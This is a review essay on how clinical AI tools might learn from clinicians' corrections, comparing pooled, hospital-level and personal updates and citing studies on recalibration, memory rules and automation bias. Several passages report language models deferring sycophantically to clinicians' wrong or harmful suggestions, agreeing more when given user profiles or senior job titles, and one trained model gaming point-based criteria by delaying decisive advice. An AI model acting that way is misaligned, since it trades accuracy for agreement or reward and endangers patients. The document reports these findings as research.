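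There is some evidence of this outside thought experiments. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study that trained a model to earn points for each item on a list. The model could delay the decisive advice, such as calling an ambulance, and make up the points with extra suggestions. When judged on physicians' criteria that weren't used in the training, its answers were less appropriate than those of the model without this training. In another study, a new prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points according to one judge and 13.1 according to another, but it also cut correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. Both studies tested models, and neither measured harm to patients.

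The release test has to be independent of the AI judge that picked the winning version, or it will repeat that judge's mistakes. Adding a second AI judge is not enough, because different models can share the same errors. Abou Mrad and colleagues want the final comparison to use sealed cases and assessors who had no part in building the judge or choosing the update, and who don't know the judge's scores. This is necessary even when the judge's agreement with clinicians is high. If 5 notes in 100 are unsafe, a judge that passes every note agrees with clinicians 95% of the time but misses all 5 unsafe notes.

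AI judges can also supply training labels in place of clinicians. Abou Mrad and colleagues found no prospective study that isolated how this substitution affects clinical measures that don't depend on the judge. For high-risk uses, they would treat a model trained on a judge's labels as investigational until such evidence exists. For a narrow, low-risk change that is easy to reverse, they would accept a blinded comparison on stored cases and a monitored release instead of a trial. They acknowledge that their proposals are untested. The FDA's guidance on PCCPs, the plans under which it authorises updates in advance, sets no validation thresholds for AI judges.

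### When hospitals disagree for good reasons

The main objection to pooling is that corrections from different places can conflict without anyone being wrong. One hospital's doctors may shorten every plan the scribe writes while another's lengthen them. A model trained on both will tend to follow whichever group sends more edits, or write plans of a length that suits neither. The consequences are worse with a risk model. Suppose patients with the same measurements have a 10% risk of sepsis at one hospital and a 30% risk at another, for reasons the model has no data on. A model trained on equal numbers of these patients from each hospital will estimate their risk at about 20%, which is wrong at both.

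Defenders of pooling reply that a single release doesn't have to treat everyone alike. The developer can correct shared errors for all users and let them choose their own preferences in settings, as Canvas did when it let clinicians specify how much detail they wanted. It can also release versions for particular specialties. Abridge requires its specialty versions to do at least as well as its general model. Risk models can include the hospital as one of their inputs.

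This works well only for differences that the developer recognises. Jeong and colleagues used an AI to sort edits into those that should apply to everyone and those that reflected a clinician's own style. The AI agreed with experts on only 13 of 25 edits, and the experts were unanimous on only 16. Removing the edits classed as personal also reduced the improvement in two of the three models. Differences that nobody has recorded are even harder to recognise. If one hospital's laboratory uses a test that gives slightly high results, its doctors may rightly reject alerts that would be sound elsewhere. The developer's reviewers would see the results without knowing about the test, so those rejections would look like mistakes.

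## The case for adapting the model at each hospital

The hospital whose laboratory test reads slightly high could fix the problem itself, because its staff probably know about the test. Supporters of local updates think such cases are common. They argue that hospitals differ so much in patients, equipment and habits that each should test a model on its own patients, adjust it where it is wrong, and keep checking it.

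### How much hospitals differ

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence of these differences. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. A model trained on patients from the specialist centres could easily overestimate the risk for patients at the others.

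Equipment can also skew a model's predictions. One model for finding hip fractures on X-rays had an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner and the urgency of the doctor's order, it dropped to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the model's apparent performance came from clues about how the hospital had handled the patient, and those clues may have a different meaning, or none, at another hospital.

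Hospitals also record the same illness differently. Across 27 studies of models that predict delirium, researchers used about ten methods to detect it, from structured interviews to reading charts afterwards. As a result, the recorded rate of delirium varied widely.

The combined effect can be large. Researchers tested a model that predicts COVID-19 deaths on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. On average, 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted. But the results varied so much that a new hospital could expect anywhere from 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted. The hospital couldn't tell from the average alone whether the model would overestimate or underestimate its patients' risk.

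### Testing at every site, repeatedly

Developers usually test a model on patients from outside the site where they built it, to show that it works elsewhere. This is called external validation. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* that passing such a test at a few sites is weak evidence that a model will work at the next one, especially if its inputs reflect how a hospital delivers care. They write that if a model that predicts readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

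They want each hospital to test the model on its own past records and then run it in silent mode, with the predictions hidden from clinicians. The hospital would compare the predictions with what happened, adjust the model using data from this period, and repeat the test at intervals after the model goes live. Their main example is Epic, which responded to criticism of its first sepsis model by announcing that it would tune the model to each hospital's patients.

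The article is a two-page argument and doesn't compare hospitals that validated locally with those that didn't. Its call to replace external validation also goes further than most. *From bedside to bench* (2026) calls external validation "essential for any tool intended for use beyond the development setting", though it says researchers must repeat it as patients and care change. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a local study before a hospital adopts a model, but they also want more multi-site studies.

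This milder position is more convincing. The range of 23 to 189 deaths came from external validation, and a hospital choosing between two products has no local results for either. But local testing itself has wide support. One expert interviewed by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, called it "nonnegotiable" and cited Epic's first sepsis model as the reason.

### Four ways to adjust a model

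**Moving the alert threshold** is the smallest change because it leaves every score unchanged. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* gives the example of the Framingham score, an American formula for heart disease risk that official UK guidance once recommended. An independent test found that its risk estimates were systematically off, that using it at the thresholds of the time brought no net benefit, and that doctors needed different thresholds.

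**Recalibration** changes the scores themselves, using the formula

logit(p′) = a + b · logit(p)

Here p is the model's original risk estimate and p′ is the adjusted one. The logit of a probability p is the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Changing a shifts all the estimates up or down, and changing b spreads them out or pulls them together. If a is 0 and b is 1, the estimates stay the same.

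Suppose a hospital finds that only 10% of its patients with a score of 20% go on to have the event. With b set to 1, it needs the value of a that turns 20% into 10%. Since logit(0.20) is −1.39 and logit(0.10) is −2.20, a is about −0.81. The same shift applies to every other score. A score of 40% has a logit of −0.41, which the shift lowers to −1.22, equivalent to a risk of about 23%. The shift multiplies everyone's odds by four-ninths, which halves a probability of 20% but lowers higher probabilities by less than half.

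One group of patients can't determine both a and b, so in practice analysts would estimate them together from the scores and outcomes of all the hospital's patients. A value of b below 1 corrects a model whose estimates are too extreme. For the COVID-19 model, b averaged 0.5 across sites. With b at 0.5 and a at 0, a score of 90% becomes 75% and a score of 10% becomes 25%.

If b is positive, recalibration doesn't change the order in which a model ranks patients, so the AUC stays the same. Recalibration therefore can't fix a model like the hip-fracture one, whose ranking depended on the scanner. But according to *Developing clinical prediction models*, a 2024 guide for researchers, a common problem in new settings is that a model still ranks patients well while its risk estimates are off, and recalibration is well suited to that problem.

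Hospitals would have to repeat the correction, though. EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths after heart surgery, ranked British and Irish patients by risk about as well in 2011 as in 2001. Over that decade, its average estimate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. If we treat every patient as having the average risk, the right value of a went from about −0.3 to about −1.0, so a correction made in 2001 would have been much too small by 2011.

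For a simple alert, recalibrating the model can have the same effect as moving the threshold. If the hospital in the worked example wants alerts at a true risk of 20%, it can recalibrate and set the threshold at 20%, or leave the scores alone and set the threshold at 36%. The second option is a bad idea if clinicians can see the scores, because they would read "36%" for a patient whose risk is 20%.

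**Fine-tuning** is a limited form of retraining that continues training the existing model on local data, usually making small changes to the learned parameters. This can change the ranking, for instance by training an image model to ignore noise from a particular scanner.

**Full retraining** keeps the model's design but relearns its parameters from the hospital's own records. Mass General Brigham did roughly this with the second version of Epic's sepsis model. Wong and colleagues found that version better than the first, but their comparison can't separate the effect of local training from that of other changes to the model.

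### Which of these need clinicians' corrections?

Recalibration doesn't need clinicians' corrections. Analysts need only each patient's score and a record of whether the event happened. Choosing a threshold also starts from outcomes, which show how many cases each setting would catch and how many false alarms it would raise. Clinicians should then help decide how many false alarms are tolerable, but that is a judgement about workload and doesn't correct any patient's score.

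Fine-tuning and retraining need a right answer for every training case, and the source of that answer depends on the tool. For a sepsis model, it can come from the patient's chart. UC San Diego does this, and its definition of sepsis doesn't use the nurse's answer to the alert. For a model that outlines tumours, nothing that happens later shows where the boundary was, so the obvious source is the outlines that doctors redraw. Drafting tools are similar, because nothing that happens to the patient afterwards shows how the note should have read.

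So on the local view, the nurse's "no infection suspected" is more useful as a clue than as a training label, and training can do without it. If nurses on one ward reject twice as many alerts as nurses elsewhere, the hospital has a reason to examine that ward's patients, equipment and outcomes. Corrections also arrive sooner than outcomes. Curcin, Delaney and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Health Systems provide a glide path to safe landing for AI* that a missed cancer may not come to light for months, or ever, if the patient doesn't return.

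### Learning health systems

Somebody has to keep doing this work, and Curcin and colleagues think it belongs in a learning health system, an idea that the US Institute of Medicine first set out. Such a system studies the records of its own care, uses the findings to change that care, and measures the results, which become the data for the next round.

A standing group of clinicians, patients, data scientists and managers would agree beforehand on what counts as success for an AI tool and what should trigger an update. Curcin and colleagues imagine a hospital that introduces a sepsis alert and then tracks true and false alerts, response times, deaths and other adverse events. If false alarms were wearing out the staff, the group might change the threshold or add another input. It would fully adopt the new version only if it did at least as well as the old one. The group would also compare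 outcomes when clinicians followed the AI's advice and when they went against it, to find out whether they relied on the tool too much or too little.

Curcin and colleagues admit that this picture is idealised and that many institutions have only parts of it. UC San Diego's fortnightly checks on COMPOSER are one such part. Curcin and colleagues also argue from principles and a workshop, so their paper doesn't show that hospitals organised this way get better results from AI.

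### Objections and replies

A single hospital may have too few cases to test a model quickly. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller outcome group, usually those who had the event. If a hospital admits 4,000 patients a year and 2% develop sepsis, it sees 80 cases a year, so collecting enough would take between 15 months and two and a half years. By then the patients or the equipment may have changed.

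Youssef and colleagues reply that even small amounts of local data, collected over a short time, can help adapt a model. This is plausible for recalibration, which estimates only two numbers, but much less so for retraining a large network. Even recalibration can go wrong with few patients. If 10 out of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 5% to 17%, so the hospital might need to lower its predictions a lot or hardly at all. A small hospital should therefore prefer smaller adjustments, and sometimes make none.

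Many hospitals also lack the expertise. The FDA doesn't review many clinical decision-support systems (Stanford Medicine, 2025), so the hospital may be the first to test a tool independently. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, has said he doesn't believe any US health system can validate an algorithm in clinical use. That seems too strong, given what UC San Diego and Mass General Brigham have done, but those are large academic systems. Legal scholars have warned that smaller community hospitals may not have the resources to do the same, according to OR Manager (2025), a publication for surgical managers.

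One reply is that the vendor can do the technical work for each site. Another comes from the Paragon Health Institute, a think tank. Its plan for overseeing medical AI is meant to limit the burden by relying on existing safety processes and distributed data networks. These networks usually let hospitals analyse data together while each keeps its own records, which could spread the cost of testing. But a hospital would still need some recent cases of its own to know whether a tool worked on its patients.

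The third objection is that local retraining creates many versions to test and repair. If a vendor's 200 customers each retrain twice a year, someone has to test 400 new versions annually. When the vendor finds a flaw in the original design, it has to repair 200 models that now differ from one another. Hospitals may not know what they are running. Davis (2026) writes in *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* that AI programs already affect patients and staff "in ways that most institutions do not yet fully see".

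Curcin and colleagues would have each hospital log the version in use, the data behind it and the people who reviewed it. These records help trace errors, but they don't reduce the testing. A better reply to the objection is that most adjustments needn't produce a new model. If 200 hospitals only recalibrate, they all run the same model with different values of a and b. The vendor can then repair it once, though each hospital should recheck its values after the repair. The objection is serious mainly for fine-tuning and retraining.

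Recalibration can also mislead when staff miss cases, a problem that better tracking wouldn't solve. In the worked example, the hospital lowered its scores because only half the expected events appeared in its records. Its patients may have been healthier, or the staff may have missed half the cases, as could happen with delirium on a ward that rarely checks for it. In that case, recalibration would lower the predicted risk where patients most needed the warning. Before adjusting a model to local outcomes, a hospital should have someone review a sample of the patients recorded as not having had the event.

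### Gottlieb's proposal

A hospital that changes a model enough may also legally become its manufacturer, with duties designed for companies that sell devices. Scott Gottlieb, another former FDA commissioner, now at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, addressed part of this problem in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2026. *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, a summary of his article by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, says he wants Congress to create a framework specifically for models that academic medical centres, the hospitals attached to medical schools, develop and use themselves. The law would regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. Three experts who spoke to RAPS supported the plan.

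Some academic centres are also asking for more regulatory freedom. In February 2026, UC Health, the University of California's system of six academic health centres, proposed "regulatory sandboxes" for AI to the US health department. A sandbox is usually a supervised trial during which the regulator relaxes some of its rules.

Starting with academic centres makes sense because they are the most likely to have the cases and staff to adapt a model well. But a framework for models these centres build and use themselves would do little to help a community hospital that wants to retrain a product it has bought.

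## The case for letting a tool learn from the clinician who uses it

Clinicians within one hospital want different things from the same tool. If one doctor writes plans as bullet points and another writes paragraphs, a version tuned to the hospital's average may suit neither. A personal update changes only what one clinician sees. The clinician who makes the correction gets the benefit, perhaps with the next patient, without waiting for a vendor or a committee, and is well placed to notice if the change was bad. A mistaken correction affects only that clinician's patients, though over a few years that can be a lot of people.

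### Learning a writing style

Drafting tools are the obvious place to start. In *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes*, several physicians asked for more personalisation, and one described having to edit notes to make them "more in my own voice".

Microsoft lets users of its Dragon Copilot scribe pick templates, save prompts and set style preferences themselves, so they know what they have changed. DeepScribe, another scribe company, instead advertises that its software studies a clinician's past notes and then "absorbs every tweak, edit, or change you make" and applies it to future notes, but this claim is not a measured result. In radiology, *Coarse-to-Fine Personalized LLM Impressions for Streamlined Radiology Reports* (Sun, Leong and Li, 2025) describes a similar system that drafts the "impression", a report's summary of its findings, and then uses human feedback to match each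 radiologist's style.

Applying every edit to later notes would be a mistake. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that clinicians also edit to correct errors, restore missing details and satisfy billing and legal scrutiny. Suppose a doctor deletes "possible heart failure" from a draft because a scan has just ruled it out. If the tool then left heart failure out of the doctor's notes on other patients, it would be treating a fact about one patient as a general rule.

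Even a real preference can change what a note means. Jeong and colleagues count bullet points, abbreviations and the order of problems as personal style, but they say that how confidently a clinician states a diagnosis and how much detail they cut can be personal style too. A tool that learned to drop the word "possible" from one doctor's diagnoses would change the medical content.

Little research has examined how well any of this works with real clinicians. Jeong and colleagues describe an earlier study that learned a user's preferences from edits, but the edits were simulated and the tasks included summarising news and writing emails. They leave the use of clinicians' personal edits to future work.

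### Testing a tool while it changes

In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) make a broader argument for tools that keep learning. They think locking the parameters suits language models badly, because text in the prompt can still change a model's behaviour and users' habits change too, so the system that patients depend on doesn't stay fixed. They also expect hospitals to run many models that affect one another, which would make testing each one alone impractical.

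A tool's surroundings affect how well it works. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that matched specialists on stored data but failed in clinics in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out.

Rosenthal and colleagues propose "dynamic deployment," in which training, use and monitoring happen at the same time. The hospital would collect readmission rates, the time doctors spend on each note, expert reviews and users' comments. It could respond by retraining the model, rewriting its prompt, changing the screen or teaching the users, and it would keep measuring how the whole system performed. To find out whether patients benefited, it could compare the changing system with a control group that didn't have it.

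Advocates cite as precedent a type of early-stage trial, more than 30 years old, in which results from earlier participants update a statistical model that helps decide how to treat later ones. On this view, the hospital tests the whole process of updating the tool instead of one version of it. That is a reasonable reply to the objection that test results apply only to the version tested.

However, the comparison with these trials is limited because they adjust treatment by a rule that researchers wrote in advance, while a scribe that learns from 500 doctors' edits could change in ways nobody had specified. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that a hospital may be unable to tell which part of the system caused a decline, but they think it doesn't need to, provided that the feedback improves the results. If results get worse, though, staff have to decide what to undo. The review of trial designs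 recommends separate methods, using trials to estimate the effect on patients and routine monitoring to decide when another evaluation is due.

Continuous testing is also hard with only one clinician's cases. A doctor who sees ten cases of sepsis a year would need a decade to reach the minimum of 100 that Van Calster and colleagues cite for validation, so nobody could check a personal version of a sepsis model soon enough to be useful. By contrast, an AI scribe may produce 20 notes a day, so its user can judge a change of style within a week.

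Rosenthal and colleagues similarly expect dynamic deployment to help more with unstructured work such as writing notes than with diagnosis from images. They say the risks of continual learning might outweigh the benefits for surgical robots and systems that act without human supervision. Another obstacle is that many leading language models are proprietary, and their vendors don't let hospitals change the parameters.

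### Zhu's rules for what a tool may remember

*From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis* (Zhu, 2026) is about software that outlines organs and tumours on scans after seeing only a few examples. It sets out rules for which corrections such a tool may keep, and for whom. Zhu thinks being able to reverse a change matters more than learning quickly.

Under the proposal, the software has two kinds of memory, one of which covers only the current case. When a doctor redraws part of an outline, the software may adjust itself for that scan, which could improve the outline on the scan's remaining slices. A separate monitor, whose settings stay fixed, checks each adjustment and can restore the previous state. The software discards all these adjustments when the case ends.

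The other memory lasts from case to case. Each entry records a type of error, the circumstances, the direction of the correction and its source, but no scans or finished outlines. Zhu's reason is partly statistical. A hospital may see a particular rare condition only once or twice, too few times to learn what it looks like. But some errors, such as an outline that spills into a bright neighbouring structure, recur across many diseases, and every occurrence adds evidence about how to fix them. This memory changes only in periodic, audited batches.

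A correction enters the lasting memory only if enough clinicians repeat it in enough cases, and the hospital has to set both numbers beforehand. Clinicians needn't draw identical lines, but they must correct the same type of error in the same direction under similar circumstances.

Suppose a radiotherapy department with six doctors sets the minimum for shared memory at three doctors and ten cases. The rules would sort four invented corrections like this:

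| Correction | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| In 12 scans, four doctors trim lung tumour outlines that spill into a nearby blood vessel | It enters shared memory and can affect everyone's outlines |
| In 15 scans, one doctor extends prostate outlines slightly lower, and no colleague does so | It enters that doctor's profile and affects nobody else's outlines |
| At the end of a long shift, a doctor erases part of a tumour outline, once | It expires with the case |
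| On scans taken after brain surgery, three doctors repeatedly include a rim of scar tissue and three repeatedly exclude it | The software records the disagreement and sends similar cases for review |

Zhu sets further conditions for personal profiles. The clinician must consent, there must be enough evidence, and the clinician must always be able to override the result. The software also must not treat a clinician's speed or style of correction as a measure of competence, because difficult cases and fatigue affect both.

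The rules sensibly discard a doctor's one-off mistakes, and they avoid averaging expert disagreement, which is common, into an outline that nobody would have drawn. But a doctor who has misread a guideline will make the same wrong correction in every case, and the rules would store it in that doctor's profile as if it were a preference. Doctors who trained together may also share an error, which would then enter shared memory. Zhu recognises this second danger and says the lasting memory can fail by entrenching an institution's biases.

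The rules also delay learning from a lone specialist who is right. Suppose only one doctor in the department knows that a rare tumour tends to spread along a nerve. The first time she extends the outline to include the nerve, the software discards the change. If she keeps making it, her own outlines improve, but her colleagues' patients don't benefit until other doctors start making the same correction. Zhu acknowledges the delay and considers it the right default where safety is at stake. A hospital could shorten the delay by asking independent experts to review any correction that one specialist keeps making.

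Zhu's paper is a proposal with no clinical trial or new data, and its claims cover only the outlining of images. The pilot study it specifies would use simulated users to test whether software can recognise errors that a few clicks could repair, but it wouldn't test the memory rules. Extending those rules to other tools would also need care, because four nurses who reject the same kind of sepsis alert may all think it is wrong or may all be busy.

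*Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) describes MANANA, another system with a comparable holding stage. MANANA compares its candidate prescriptions with what the physician prescribed, then drafts a short lesson. The lesson waits in a buffer, along with a record of the cases behind it, until another part of the system updates the memory. The system still treats the physician's choice as the right answer, so the buffer doesn't guard against a physician's consistent mistakes.

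### Testing a corrected rule before keeping it

Another way to decide which corrections to keep is to test whether each one predicts other correct answers. *Answering clinicians' questions over trial evidence tables with verifiable, feedback-driven language models* (Roy Choudhury, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) does this with FD-SCoPE, a system that answers questions about a table of 159 records from cancer immunotherapy trials. Some questions ask for facts that the table implies but doesn't state, such as which platinum drug a treatment combination contains.

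When an expert corrects answers of this kind, a language model writes a short program to reproduce the corrected values. If there are at least six distinct values, the system withholds 30% of them and shows the model the rest. It keeps the program only if at least 90% of the results in each group are right. With ten corrected values, the system would show the model seven and withhold three, so the program would have to get all ten right. The model gets up to four attempts, which makes the test somewhat easier to pass by luck.

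The team supplied corrections for 299 questions and then tested the system on 1,201 others. Its score for derived values, which falls when values are wrong or missing, rose from 77.9% to 84.9%. In a separate run, the team took corrections from only half of the trials. Accuracy on the other half still rose, from 84.1% to 90.5%, so the system had learned rules that also applied to trials without corrections.

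Scores improved by more than one percentage point on ten of the 31 types of question and hardly changed on 20. The score for questions about dosing schedules rose from 21% to 93%. The score for 17 questions about anti-VEGF drugs, which restrict a tumour's blood supply, fell from 100% to 5.9% because the system reused a program it had learned for a related type of question. Testing on the withheld values couldn't reveal this problem, since they came from the type of question the program was written for. Roy Choudhury and colleagues conclude that an expert must approve each learned rule.

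No clinician used the system in the study. The "corrections" were the reference answers, so they had none of the slips, haste or disagreement that Zhu's rules are designed to handle. The experiment shows that the system can retain and reuse good corrections, but it did not test how the system handles bad ones.

Zhu's lone specialist would do better under the FD-SCoPE test, because a rule based on her corrections could pass without her colleagues' agreement. But a specialist who was consistently wrong could pass too, since the withheld values would contain the same error. The test also requires answers that a program can reproduce, which works for naming the drug in a regimen but would be much harder for deciding where a tumour ends. A hospital could combine the two approaches, using withheld cases to check that a correction generalises and other clinicians to check that it is right.

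### When a tool learns its user's habits

A personal update could leave a clinician with a tool that no longer challenges their habits. Suppose a sepsis tool raises a nurse's alert threshold each time the nurse rejects an alert. The nurse would then see fewer alerts, whether the rejections were careful or hasty. If they were hasty, patients would lose warnings they needed, and the nurse would have fewer chances to find out that the earlier rejections were mistakes.

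There is no direct evidence yet on how often this happens with clinical tools that store a user's corrections, but there is evidence that language models follow a clinician's lead within a single session. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first worked alone, then received a clinician's list of likely diagnoses and next steps with an instruction to do its own analysis.

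When the clinician's list left out the true diagnosis, the models included it less often, by an average of 5.4 percentage points. The drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. It was 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-4o also repeated 77.8% of the clinician's suggestions that expert raters had judged potentially fatal, the most severe category, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%.

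The same openness to the clinician's views can help. When the list included the right answer, the models named it an average of 20.4 points more often, though some of that gain came from copying. Telling three of the models that the clinician was unsure restored the accuracy they had lost to misleading lists and kept the benefit of good ones, so the problem is partly one of design.

Stored information about a user seems to increase a model's tendency to agree with that user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, gave 14 general-purpose models messages containing claims that often called for correction or qualification. Placing a profile of the user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. The users were synthetic and the questions weren't clinical. *Recalling Too Well* (2026)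 found that models with memory systems agreed with users at the expense of accuracy more than models that were given the earlier conversation. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts what to remember.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that memory profiles increased agreement with the user in some models but not others, and argues that personalisation should do more than mirror the user. Developers of a clinical tool could follow this advice by letting the profile control the layout and wording of a note but not the diagnoses the tool suggests.

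### Different answers for the same patient

Personal updates can also give two colleagues different outputs for the same patient. A radiologist's tool might draw a wide outline around a tumour while the radiotherapist's draws a tight one. The difference could be useful if it prompted them to talk, but they might never learn that the outlines differed. If the patient came to harm, investigators would need each clinician's stored profile as well as the model version.

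A profile could change clinical answers even if it held only the user's job title. In *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), who did not write the memory rules, gave three models 308 multiple-choice cases along with a clinician's answer, changing only the description of the clinician. When the model's own answer differed from the clinician's, Claude Sonnet 5 switched 3.5% of the time for a medical student and 14.4% of the time for a specialist. GPT-4o switched 0.8% of the time when told that the physician had got all nine previous cases wrong, and 18.8% of the time when told that the physician had got all nine right.

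Some deference to specialists makes sense because they are right more often. But a tool that defers in this way would give a junior doctor's correct objection less weight than the same objection from a senior doctor. Careless or hostile feedback could also steer a tool that learns directly from its user, especially if nobody else has to approve the change. For anything beyond style, a hospital could require the tool to keep the standard output available next to the personalized one, so that the clinician and colleagues can see what the personalization has changed.

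## How accurate are clinicians' corrections?

Training a model on corrections makes sense only if they are right more often than the outputs they replace. That depends as much on the model's accuracy as on the clinician's. Most corrections to a model that is often wrong will be sound, but if the model is nearly always right, most may be mistakes, even when good doctors make them.

### When the model is more accurate than the reviewer

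Suppose a model answers a yes/no question, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and is right 95% of the time. A reviewer who reads the same X-rays is right 90% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning that the reviewer is no more likely to slip on the X-rays the model gets wrong than on any others. In 1,000 cases we would expect:

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
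|---|---|---|
| Model right | 855 | 95 |
| Model wrong | 45 | 5 |

The model and the reviewer disagree in 95 + 45 = 140 cases, or 14%. The reviewer is wrong in 95 of them, or about 68%. A hospital that went with the reviewer in every disagreement would lower its accuracy from 95% to 90%. A developer who trained the model on these corrections would mostly teach it errors.

A less accurate model could learn more from the same reviewer's corrections. If the model were right only 80% of the time, the reviewer would disagree with it in 26% of cases and be right in 69% of those disagreements. Under these assumptions, corrections are right more than half the time only when the reviewer is more accurate than the model.

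The accuracy that counts is the model's accuracy on the outputs under review, which can be far below its overall accuracy. At the setting the San Diego team chose for COMPOSER, only about 20 in 100 sepsis alerts were true. A nurse who judged 90% of patients correctly, septic or not, would reject 72 of the 80 false alerts and 2 of the 20 true ones, so 97% of the rejections would be right. (The other two could still be the most expensive clicks of the month.)

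Diagnostic language models may be closer to the fracture example. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) concludes from such studies that AI alone can outperform people who have access to the same AI, but adds that the tests don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. The doctor and the model also have the same information in a written case, whereas at the bedside the doctor can see that the patient looks grey and is breathing fast. An objection based on those signs is more likely to be right than the doctor's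 average accuracy would suggest.

The assumption of independent errors is also unrealistic, because doctors and models tend to find the same cases hard. A simulation in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) shows this. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant displayed possible diagnoses in some consultations and ran unseen in the background in the rest, so the team could count how often doctors made its mistakes without having seen them. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 38.8% of the unassisted consultations and 55.8% of the assisted ones. The difference could be due to chance, but even 38.8% is a high rate of agreement for doctors who hadn't seen the assistant's output.

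Corrections are slightly less accurate when the reviewer and the model make some of the same errors. Suppose the reviewer in the fracture example, still right 90% of the time overall, repeats 40% of the model's errors. The reviewer then catches 30 of the model's 50 errors instead of 45, and wrongly objects to 80 of its correct answers. The reviewer is now wrong in about 73% of their disagreements.

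However, a clinician usually sees the model's answer before objecting to it, and may reconsider. If the reviewer with independent errors dropped two thirds of the mistaken objections and one third of the sound ones, about 32 wrong corrections and 30 right ones would remain. About half the corrections would then be wrong, down from 68%, but this improvement depends on the reviewer dropping mistaken objections more often than sound ones.

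### Errors that clinicians accept

Clinicians often defer to AI when they shouldn't. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

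| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, still got more than half of these mammograms wrong, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

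The review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias, but warns against applying the percentages directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the later cases, far more than a hospital should tolerate from a real product. It's unclear which way that biases the result. Frequent errors might make readers warier than they would be at work. A brief on medical AI from AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, notes that people monitor a system less closely when it is highly reliable, so rare errors may be the easiest to miss.

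AI can also mislead readers by missing a cancer. In an eye-tracking study reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median share of cancers readers caught fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time.

Doctors also miss errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, who gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. On average the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, and at least 13 of the 20 missed each one. Only one doctor dealt with all four, yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

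Training in AI doesn't seem to solve this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered the critical evaluation of AI output. Each then diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% of the physicians consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with unaltered advice. Their leading diagnoses were right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%. These averages include the three cases where the advice was sound, so the harm on the other three was probably greater.

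AHRQ attributes errors like these to several cognitive biases. Automation bias grows under time pressure and heavy workloads, the same conditions that lead hospitals to buy AI. Clinicians may also check an output less thoroughly when it confirms what they already suspected, or stop looking for alternatives once the AI has offered a plausible diagnosis. AHRQ also worries that radiologists who rely on AI could gradually lose some of their ability to read scans without it. If so, their corrections would get worse as the models improved.

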